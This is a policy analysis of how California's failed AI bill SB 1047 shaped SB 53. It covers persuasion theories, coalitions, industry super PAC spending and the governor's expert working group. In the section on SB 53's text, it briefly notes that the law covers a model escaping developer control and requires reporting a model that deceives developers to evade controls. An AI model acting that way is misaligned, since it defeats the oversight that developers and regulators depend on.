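The overlap between the two bills' supporters is a problem for the whole comparison with a radical flank. A radical flank is a separate group that continues to make its demands while moderates make theirs. SB 1047 was dead by 2025, and its author and two of its three sponsors were promoting SB 53. The radicals and the moderates were largely the same people, so nobody needed to choose the moderates over the radicals.

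### How well the case fits

The door-in-the-face experiments are a closer match. The same senator put both bills before the same governor, the cause was public safety, and the second bill clearly asked for less. Newsom, unlike the legislature, had refused the first request.

The delay is the most serious mismatch. Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill more than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. If three minutes are enough to remove the effect in a restaurant, any obligation Newsom felt in September 2024 had probably gone by the time SB 53 reached him.

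Contrast might last longer than obligation, because it depends only on someone continuing to compare the two bills. Journalists did so constantly. Transformer called SB 53 "watered-down" and wrote that the ghost of SB 1047 lived on in it. But reminders of an earlier bill can also hurt the new one. In the theory that Miller and colleagues used, a standard far outside the range someone considers reasonable makes the next item seem milder, while a standard near the edge of that range makes the next item seem more like the standard. People who worried that lobbyists would persuade Newsom that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had rejected were worried about this second effect.

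The experiments also concern people who decide within seconds whether to give up an afternoon. Newsom had staff to analyse the bill, lobbyists on both sides and weeks to think, so first impressions should matter less. His administration was also openly negotiating over the text, while people in the experiments don't see themselves as negotiating. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) covers research suggesting that the technique can backfire with people who think in less concrete terms.

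The effect depends on what the person refusing perceives, so a sincere request should produce at least as much guilt, obligation or contrast as a fake one. This largely answers the common objection that Wiener wanted SB 1047 to pass, whereas experimenters choose a first request that they expect people to refuse. Sincerity does matter to the separate question of whether advocates could plan such a sequence.

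The effect explains the votes in the legislature even less well, because most legislators had supported SB 1047 and it could apply only to the minority who had opposed it. In the Assembly, five of the twelve opponents who still held seats voted for SB 53. They most resemble the students in Cialdini's experiment, but SB 53 was also a much milder bill, which could explain their votes, and there is no control group of similar members who had never faced SB 1047.

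### Former critics and their comparisons

Several people who fought SB 1047 later spoke well of SB 53. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, writes that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, calls SB 53 a better first step than the previous year's "heavy-handed" SB 1047.

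These critics may have made such comparisons because of a contrast effect, in which SB 53 seemed milder to them after SB 1047 than it would have seemed alone. They could also have compared the two bills accurately and preferred the lighter one. Their praise does not show whether contrast played a part.

The reasons they gave mostly concern SB 53 itself. Reason Foundation liked the law because it relies on disclosure, leaves room for experiment and refers to existing national and international standards, which would have appealed to a libertarian think tank in any year. It also criticised parts of the law, warning that the regular summaries of risk assessments that large developers must send the state could become "bureaucratic sludge". Ball also gave measured support, telling Transformer that SB 53 would do little to raise the average American's trust in AI companies, but that this did not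 mean the bill wasn't worth doing.

Many opponents were not won over. Technology companies had warned in 2024 that liability would stifle small firms. By 2025, Transformer reported, they were complaining about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin of Encode. If contrast had strongly influenced industry lobbyists, they should have found the paperwork trivial next to the liability they had just escaped. Instead they objected to the next-worst thing, though more quietly than before.

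### A bill that started small

SB 53's history in 2025 looks more like the opposite technique, foot-in-the-door, in which the requester starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. In an early experiment, psychologists telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked to send five or six men to go through the women's cupboards for two hours. These women were more than twice as likely to agree as those who were asked only about the visit.

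The foot-in-the-door technique suits legislative timetables better than door-in-the-face. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found that the length of the delay between requests made no difference to its effect, which averaged .17, about the same as the .15 they found for door-in-the-face. It can also work when someone else makes the second request. In Snyder and Cunningham's experiment, 52% of the people who had first received a small request agreed to help a different organisation, compared with 33% of the control group. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributed such results to several processes, including commitment and a desire to be consistent, and noted that the technique sometimes fails or reduces compliance.

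SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill when the Senate passed it 37–0 in May, and it expanded afterwards. There is little sign that the first vote committed senators to supporting the final text. Eight opposed it, including at least five who had voted for the early version, since only three of the Senate's 40 members had not. Some of the 29 who voted for the final text may have felt committed by their earlier vote, but most had supported the much stricter SB 1047 and didn't need that commitment to support SB 53.

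Newsom had approved nothing in May, so the small version of the bill could not have committed him. He took his own small first step in the veto letter, where he promised to work with the legislature on a new approach. If a desire for consistency influenced him, he was more likely trying to be consistent with that promise than with his refusal, and the promise also came out of SB 1047's defeat.

Wiener also asked for a lot in July 2025 and then retreated by September, in direct talks with the governor's office. That exchange was closer to the experimental conditions than anything else that happened over the two years. If Newsom's side felt any pull to return a concession, it could have been responding to the audits and penalties Wiener had just given up, and Wiener could have made that concession even if SB 1047 had never existed.

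### What would show contrast at work

A survey could test whether considering a bill like SB 1047 first makes one like SB 53 seem less burdensome. Researchers would show legislative staff from another state a summary of SB 53 and ask how burdensome it seemed. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read about SB 1047 and say whether they would support it. If those who rejected SB 1047 found SB 53 less burdensome than did similar staff who had read only about SB 53, the comparison would have changed their judgement. That would show that contrast could have influenced people in Sacramento, but the survey couldn't establish whether it did.

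Evidence about Newsom himself would have to come from his office. It could include a briefing note in which advisers urged him to sign SB 53 because it was far lighter than the bill he had vetoed. Stronger evidence would be a change of mind, by him or his advisers, about something in both bills, such as published safety plans or incident reports. If Newsom had called these duties excessive in 2024 and modest in 2025, the earlier bill might have changed his sense of what was reasonable, although other events of that year could have done so too.

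Governor Newsom's veto letter suggests that refusing SB 1047 did not make SB 53 easier for him to sign, because he had already endorsed safety protocols in the letter. Judging by his public statements, he had never opposed the parts of SB 1047 that survived in SB 53, so he did not need the contrast with a larger bill to accept them.

None of the people quoted by Transformer says that SB 1047 made SB 53 easier to accept. In a statement reported by MultiState, Wiener said that the working group's draft report built on conversations about AI that the legislature had begun the year before, thereby crediting SB 1047 with starting a discussion. Tran, an outside observer, does write that an earlier failure shaped SB 53's success, but attributes this to the working group and the revisions that followed its report.

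## Did the failed bill leave behind gains that were hard to reverse?

A failed bill can leave its supporters with things they can reuse, such as a draft, a list of allies or a governor's promise. According to the ratchet account, SB 1047 left enough of these to give SB 53 a head start, and opponents could not easily take them away. The evidence for the head start is much stronger than the evidence that it was hard to reverse.

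Supporters made a version of this argument soon after the veto. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the AI safety movement, used anonymous sources in the SB 1047 camp to list what they had gained by fighting. They had shown the political left that they would oppose large technology companies, put their warnings on record and made their opponents do the same, and learned that most Californians and most legislators agreed with them. "Next year we'll get the actual policy victory," he wrote, or perhaps the year after that, or the one after that. He made this forecast before the outcome was known, but he allowed so many extra years that almost nothing could have proved it wrong.

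### Softening up and path dependence

Political scientists have two theories of how past attempts to pass a law help later ones. John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He found that advocates spend years giving speeches, publishing papers and introducing bills with little hope of passing them, so that officials and the public get used to an idea. He called this "softening up". It matters because a crisis, an election or an official report makes a subject urgent for only a few months, and an unfamiliar proposal will probably fail in that time.

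Wiener's timing in 2025 fits Kingdon's theory well. In January the working group's recommendations were still months away. "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill," Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED, adding that he might include the recommendations later (*California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*). When the group reported in June, his bill had already passed the Senate, and he rewrote it within three weeks.

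If SB 1047 weakened its critics' opposition, they should have moved from disputing whether to regulate frontier models to arguing about how. The California Chamber of Commerce moved in that direction. In 2024 it complained, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September 2025 the Chamber and two other trade groups asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", which would have covered more developers than SB 53's heaviest duties do. They may only have wanted smaller rivals to face the same requirements as their largest members, and a mild bill gave them less reason to dispute whether models should be regulated. Still, they had stopped arguing that the state should not regulate the models themselves.

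Path dependence is a stricter idea, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it rises to 3/4. Early draws therefore affect the eventual mix of colours far more than late ones.

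Pierson borrows his explanation of why politics might work like this from the economist W. Brian Arthur. People stick with an existing arrangement because they do not want to pay start-up costs twice, they get better at what they have practised, they gain from doing what others do, and they back what they expect to win. All four reasons apply to laws in force. A pension scheme, for example, has recipients who will defend it. A vetoed bill provides no benefits and imposes no duties, so SB 1047 could have had only weaker effects of this kind.

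### The text

SB 53's wording is closer to SB 1047's than its new terms suggest. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly privacy committee analysed in 2024 defined a safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks. SB 53 uses the same five words to define a frontier AI framework, so the late change of name did not alter the core of the definition.

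SB 53 also covers the same kinds of disasters as SB 1047, involving weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits autonomously, and it adds a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. During 2025, legislators added an exemption to SB 53 for information that is already public, and SB 1047 had a similar one.

Other parts of SB 53 came from elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as well as SB 1047. Developers must now report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, a requirement with no direct equivalent in SB 1047's list of incidents.

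Because Wiener's staff had SB 1047's text, they didn't have to start again on definitions that companies, lawyers and committees had already scrutinized. But drafting a bill is easier than winning votes for it, and anyone could have copied the published text. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that passed both houses of that state's legislature in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as SB 1047. SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. If RAISE's drafters took the deadline from SB 1047, then on this point SB 1047's influence lasted longer in New York than in California.

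### Sponsors and supporters

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned for SB 53. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is not even listed as a registered supporter of SB 53. At least one of its staff continued the work elsewhere. KQED reported in 2024 that Nathan Calvin was the fund's senior policy counsel, and by September 2025 he was Encode's general counsel.

The wider coalition changed much more. The table compares the organisations listed in the Assembly privacy committee's analyses of the two bills. It counts Encode's three entries for SB 53 as one supporter, and it counts groups that offered to drop their opposition if the bill changed as opponents.

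| | SB 1047, mid-2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 39 | 54 | 10 |
| Opponents | 21 | 9 | 9 |

Apart from the two returning sponsors, the groups listed as supporters of both bills are the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the activist network Indivisible, Redwood Research, Apart Research, Nonlinear, Momentum, Elicit and Depict.ai. Most of the small AI companies, venture funds and student groups that had backed SB 1047 did not back SB 53. Its new supporters included the state's main labour federation, the University of California, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and Anthropic.

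The comparison somewhat understates how much the two coalitions overlapped, because the 2024 list was compiled before SB 1047's most public months. More supporters joined that summer, and registered opponents eventually numbered 165. Even so, SB 53's coalition was mostly new. Some newcomers may have joined because the 2024 fight had made the subject familiar, but unions and parents had other reasons to worry about AI by 2025, and the university stood to host CalCompute.

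Dean Ball had feared something like this new coalition. After the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he warned safety advocates against allying with unions and campaigners against disinformation to seek much broader regulation. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as whistleblower protection or transparency. Alexander replied that companies had ignored earlier concessions and asked whom a few more would win over. Advocates eventually found broader allies and also wrote the narrower bill, which won over Ball, among others.

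Opponents were more consistent than supporters across the two bills. All nine groups that opposed SB 53 had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though four of them, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, softened their position from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended". The SB 1047 opponents that dropped out included groups with little stake in frontier models, such as the California Land Title Association.

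### Legislators and a governor on record

In January 2025, Wiener told KQED that the legislature was "on record" as willing to grapple with catastrophic AI risks. Members who had voted for a strict bill would have struggled to explain voting against a mild one, and no Assembly member who supported SB 1047 voted against SB 53. But they might have supported a mild bill anyway, and a member's voting record is useful only while that member is in office. Some of SB 1047's supporters had left the legislature by 2025. Two others on FastDemocracy's list of votes for the bill, Timothy Grayson and Eloise Gómez Reyes, had moved from the Assembly to the Senate. The California Legislature's record of the Senate vote in May 2025 shows Grayson supporting SB 53 and no vote from Reyes.

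In his veto letter, Newsom promised further action and rejected two arguments that opponents might use against the next bill. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve", or that California had no role in regulating the technology's possible effects on national security. In 2025, when Newsom was still governor, OpenAI told him that AI developers should have to comply only with federal standards (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). He could not easily have accepted that position without retreating from what he himself had written.

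While SB 53 awaited a signature, Zeff asked Wiener for his message to the governor. Wiener replied, "we heard you", praised the veto message and said that Newsom had "laid out a path, and we followed that path". The flattery was meant to make SB 53 harder to veto. If the bill followed Newsom's own path, vetoing it would have meant repudiating his veto message and the working group he had convened.

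Unlike the text, the allies and the legislators' votes, this commitment would not have existed without the defeat. But nothing forced Newsom to honour it. Alexander thought it was worthless, comparing the new expert panel to O.J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer.

### Public attention

SB 1047 drew in people who rarely take sides on state bills. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Elon Musk and the newspaper's editorial board supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together.

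Much of the attention SB 1047 had gained was gone by September 2025, when Transformer reported that companies were complaining about SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office rather than in op-eds. Losing that attention probably helped SB 53, since Newsom could sign it without a public quarrel with the industry.

Knowledge of how opponents behave lasted longer. In Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that people learned from the 2024 fight which requirements companies would resist, where they would lobby and what coalitions they would form. This is the learning that Arthur described, and both sides could use it.

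### Wiener's housing bills

Wiener had revived a defeated proposal before. In 2018 he introduced SB 827, which would have overridden local zoning rules to allow apartment buildings near train stations and busy bus stops. It failed in its first committee. A revised bill, SB 50, reached the Senate floor in January 2020, where it got 18 votes to 15, three short of the 21 it needed, KQED reported. Within hours he introduced two placeholder housing bills and promised to "get something big done this year".

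Both bills died in the Assembly that year, but Wiener brought their ideas back in bills that became law in 2021 and 2023. In October 2025, eleven days after signing SB 53, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops in the state's most urban counties. That had been the central idea of SB 827 more than seven years earlier.

Wiener opens with an ambitious bill, finds out what opponents will not accept, and returns with a narrower one. He appears to have done the same with SB 53. The housing history therefore supports a simpler explanation than the ratchet, which is that Wiener keeps trying. He would probably have brought back some AI bill in 2025 even if SB 1047 had left him few allies and an unhelpful veto letter. Softening up also seems to explain housing better than AI, because SB 53 took one year, while legislators had seven to get used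 to building near transit. During those seven years, the pro-housing movement grew and many of the housing bill's early opponents left office.

Wiener's successes are also a biased sample. People remember SB 827 and SB 1047 as useful defeats because laws followed them. In 2023 Wiener got a bill through the legislature to decriminalise psilocybin and some other psychedelics. Newsom vetoed it and invited a new bill with guidelines for therapeutic use. Wiener returned in 2024 with a narrower bill about supervised therapy, but the Senate Appropriations Committee killed it that May, the same month it let SB 1047 through, so no law followed the veto.

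Suppose a legislator loses with twenty ambitious bills, then introduces a milder version of each, and eight of the milder versions (40%) become law. In those eight cases, defeat would seem to have led to victory, even if every milder bill would have had the same 40% chance without an earlier loss. To find out whether losing helped, one would have to compare the milder bills with equally mild ones that had no failed predecessor.

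### The money on the other side

The fight over SB 1047 could also have left gains for its opponents. According to Astral Codex Ten, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill more publicly than anyone else. In August 2025, as SB 53 moved through the Assembly, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta launched its own super PAC for California the same month.

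Leading the Future started with about $100 million and wants light national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), described the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. If SB 1047 provoked this spending, it made every later AI bill harder to pass.

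The money probably bought less than its donors hoped. Stan cites a count that puts spending by AI super PACs on all sides at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The total includes spending by Public First, an Anthropic-backed rival network that wants stronger safeguards. The figures for individual races below come from Stan, from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and from Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

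| 2026 race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
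| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| San Francisco's House seat | Public First Action, a group tied to Public First: a reported $3 million for Scott Wiener, on top of earlier support | Wiener won |

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's clearest success. It could discourage other state legislators from writing AI bills, because he had co-written the RAISE Act. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. After that primary the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and links the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future still spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White argues that super PACs back near-certain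 winners partly to inflate their success rates, so the number of its candidates who won is weak evidence of its influence.

Writing AI bills did not end Wiener's career. In November 2026, San Francisco's voters elected him to succeed Nancy Pelosi in Congress, although she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). At least $18 million in spending backed him, compared with $5 million for Chan (Zhou and Gilman, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026). He had other advantages, including long experience, so his victory does not show that voters rewarded his AI bills.

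### Did SB 1047 cause the spending?

Only a small part of this spending can plausibly be traced to SB 1047. The best evidence for a link is that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both opposed the bill, and the firm's founders and OpenAI's president later became Leading the Future's main donors. But Sledge explains that their model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. They could have copied Fairshake even if California had never debated frontier models. By August 2025 the donors also had newer reasons to act, including the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the Senate's removal of a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill.

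SB 1047 may have shown investors that a large state legislature would pass a strict AI bill by a wide margin. They would have learned this from the legislature's vote, not from Newsom's veto, and they would have had even more reason to spend if he had signed the bill. The super PACs are therefore hard to count as a harm caused by the veto.

There is also little sign that they influenced SB 53. The September cuts came within weeks of the August launches, but trade groups had been asking for changes since at least July. Wiener told Zeff that such groups had "never really impacted how I approach policy". Few politicians would admit to being influenced, though he answered after the cuts had become public.

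### Which provisions survived

If SB 1047 had set a minimum standard, later bills should have at least met it. The table tracks five of SB 1047's provisions through the main versions of SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, February 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
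| Independent audits | From 2026 | No | From 2030 | No |
| Duty of care and liability | Yes | No | No | No |

Audit requirements were dropped, restored and dropped again, so SB 1047 had not made them hard to remove. Requirements for published safety plans and incident reports also disappeared for five months, returning only after the working group had recommended transparency, and liability never came back. SB 1047 worked more like a first draft, from which negotiators kept the parts that companies had fought least. Tech Brew likewise describes SB 53 as reusing some of the earlier bill's less contentious elements.

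SB 53 is a more plausible example of a gain that is hard to reverse, because it is in force. Undoing it would take a majority in both houses and a governor's signature, or an act of Congress that overrides it. From January 2027, state agencies must send the legislature annual reports on safety incidents and on whether to update the law's definitions, which gives legislators a regular reason to return to the subject. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called SB 53 "really a first step" in an interview with Tech Brew. The Center for AI Safety told the same publication that it still wants external audits and a ban on some risky releases, both of which SB 1047 contained.

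A law can also make it harder for its supporters to win stronger rules. Companies that have organised their compliance around disclosure can present SB 53 as a settlement and resist anything stricter. The law already bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules for frontier models, a restriction legislators added in 2025. If Pierson is right that early steps count most, choosing transparency first may make it harder for California to return to liability.

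## What did the governor's expert working group contribute?

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models came from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, whereas most of the bill's other effects came from the campaign for it and would have happened even if he had signed it. The group gave Wiener a reason to expand SB 53 and gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign it, but it had much less control over what the law required.

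### From the veto to the signature

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were to start from a "science-based trajectory analysis" of what frontier models could do and the risks that followed. He had faulted SB 1047 for lacking this analysis.

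The working group released its draft report on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Both were on schedule. In December, the co-leads had promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). Scott Alexander had assumed that Newsom ordered the study to put off a decision, as politicians sometimes do.

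The group's draft did not immediately change SB 53. Wiener amended the bill on 27 March, nine days after the draft came out, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing still describes a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Meanwhile, the group received more than 60 comments, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter of them.

Wiener added the transparency duties to the bill on 8 July, after the working group's final report. He announced them the next day, when Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said they would "codify" the group's recommendations. A week later the Assembly privacy committee added independent audits and other provisions, and it credited the report for those too.

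In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2025) called the report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that SB 53 "builds on" it.

### Who wrote the report

Fei-Fei Li, the best known of the three leaders, is a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. She argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would harm start-ups, academic research and open-source development, in which outsiders can download and modify a model. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, had invested in her company, World Labs. The other leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

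Supporters of SB 1047 therefore had some reason to expect a report that favoured the industry. But the leaders had help writing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names 23 contributors, and two dozen outside experts reviewed the draft. The reviewers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who doubts many claims about catastrophic risk from AI.

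The result relieved safety advocates. The Transparency Coalition, which had criticised the amended SB 1047 as too weak, titled its response to the draft *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*. Its adviser Steve Wimmer found the final version a positive step, according to the coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Li's involvement probably helped SB 53 more than a known supporter's would have, because she had fought SB 1047 and opponents could not easily dismiss her as an alarmist. In a joint statement that the governor's office published on signing day, she, Cuéllar and Chayes gave the law mild praise, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

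### Trust but verify

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should use their knowledge. They also profit from those models, so outsiders should be able to check their claims.

The group supported this with case histories. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers made good predictions of global warming while the company called such predictions speculative. The group argued that in both cases, independent assessment could have given officials the evidence sooner.

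A case study of the internet supports acting early. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned for years about weak security, but by the time the internet became commercial, its flaws were hard to remove.

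Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were. Bommasani and colleagues had already written that they were not claiming AI companies had the same motives. A stronger objection is that the group picked these cases because secrecy had done harm, so the cases cannot show how often secrecy is harmful. They do illustrate why a state might not want to rely on a company's account of its own product.

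### Evidence before harm

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence could have ruled out almost any law about catastrophic risk, because AI had not yet caused a catastrophe. The working group avoided this problem by defining evidence broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing, theory and comparisons with other technologies. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. It also pointed to developers' test results, which suggested that the risks had grown since the veto.

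The group argued that the state should make rules that produce evidence where it was missing. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects once people use them. Mandatory disclosure, outside testing and incident reports would help fill these gaps, and legislators could then decide whether they needed stricter rules.

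The group's most useful idea for SB 53 was to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to require disclosure. Newsom had treated it as a reason to reject SB 1047. People who think catastrophe is likely and people who think it is far-fetched can both accept a disclosure law, because it helps settle the question between them.

One weakness of the idea is that legislators can put off stricter rules indefinitely while they wait for better information. Companies also choose much of what they measure, so disclosure may not answer the most important questions. The group acknowledged that some scholars call this "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that leads to no real change. It responded that journalists, researchers and officials should be able to use the information, and that the state should plan in advance how to act on it.

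### From draft to final report

The group kept the draft's main structure but made several changes relevant to SB 53. It added evidence of risk from recent models, paid more attention to how companies use models internally, and discussed whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. It advised starting with a narrower definition of reportable incidents, so that numerous minor reports would not hide the serious ones. It also strengthened its warning against using computing power alone to decide which developers to regulate.

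The group also acknowledged that companies might challenge disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. It advised that courts are more likely to uphold a rule that requires companies to disclose uncontroversial facts and is not too burdensome.

Some commenters thought computing thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. Several pointed out that AI auditing was an immature field without agreed standards. The Assembly committee later gave a similar reason for delaying SB 53's audits until 2030.

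### Little about liability, and no endorsement

The group recommended no new liability for developers. In its report, it treats lawsuits mainly as something companies could avoid by adopting good safety practices and making them public, and it mentions insurance only in passing. The group had relevant expertise available, since one of its reviewers, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, specialises in tort law. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) also included a section on liability and insurance. The group listed the main changes it made after receiving comments, and none concerned liability.

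The reason is unclear. Newsom had not mentioned liability in his veto letter or in his request to the group, and its leaders may have seen no reason to reopen the most divisive part of SB 1047. SB 53 had never included liability, but anyone who wanted to add it would have had no support from the governor's experts.

The group also declined to argue for or against any bill, offering instead principles that officials "could consider" when writing laws. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* later went further, saying the group had called on lawmakers to pass transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener's office was more careful, saying that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the group but that the report endorsed no specific legislation.

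### What SB 53 took from the report

The table compares the group's advice with the law Newsom signed. "Dropped" means the law does not follow the advice, whether or not an earlier version of SB 53 did.

| What the group favoured | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing how developers manage risk | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Adopted |
| Publishing how developers protect model weights from theft | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
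| Explaining how much access and independence outside testers had | Large developers summarise how far outside testers were involved | Weakened |
| Independent checks on developers' claims | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection that goes beyond reports of lawbreaking | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees in certain safety roles | Weakened |
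| Mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers must report, and members of the public may | Adopted |
| A narrow definition of incidents that agencies could later widen | A narrow definition that only the legislature can widen | Weakened |
| Disclosing where training data comes from and how people use models | None, though a separate 2024 California law covers training data | Dropped |
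| Avoiding thresholds based on a company's general size | Heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Dropped |
| Using computing power as a first filter, not the only test | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue decides who has the heaviest duties | Weakened |
| Mechanisms for updating the thresholds | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature | Weakened |

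Dividing up the advice differently would change the totals, but the pattern would be similar. SB 53 kept most of the requirements for companies to describe their own practices, but weakened or left out most of the measures that would help outsiders check those descriptions. The law therefore relies more on trusting companies than the group recommended, although employees in safety roles can report problems and the state can penalise a large developer for lying about its framework.

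Outside testers lost the most between the group's recommendations and SB 53. Companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that would expose safety flaws, and the group wanted the law to protect researchers who do it in good faith, but SB 53 does not. Its whistleblower rules also leave out contractors, so they do not cover people a company hires to attack or audit its models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out.

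### Traces in the wording

The text of the law shows that the group influenced its drafters. It opens with findings by the legislature, including that the group "recommended sound principles" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Five of the group's eight key principles then reappear, one of them word for word.

In one of its principles, the group described whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's version of the sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. This omission is consistent with the removal of independent audits. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that the audits had matched the group's advice.

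Such findings create no duties, so they are weak evidence that the group shaped what companies must do. The July version of SB 53 is better evidence. The group had asked developers to make clear how much time and access outside testers got before a model's release, whether the testers were independent, and whether they were free to publish what they found. The July text required developers to disclose all of this, in similar words, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, developers only had to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

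The report's influence on the bill was therefore greatest in July. Much of what negotiators removed over the next two months was detail that Wiener and the committee had taken from the group.

### Did the report change anyone's mind?

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss described several roles research can play in government. It can gradually change how officials understand a problem, which she called enlightenment. Officials can use the fact that a study exists as a tactic, for instance to deflect demands for action. People who have already taken sides can use findings to argue their case.

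There is little sign that the working group's report changed minds about whether California should act. Newsom and Wiener had both already backed safety protocols in 2024. Newsom called the report a "roadmap", which suggests it helped with how to regulate rather than whether to. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 wrote that the report had "validated" concerns they already held about SB 1047.

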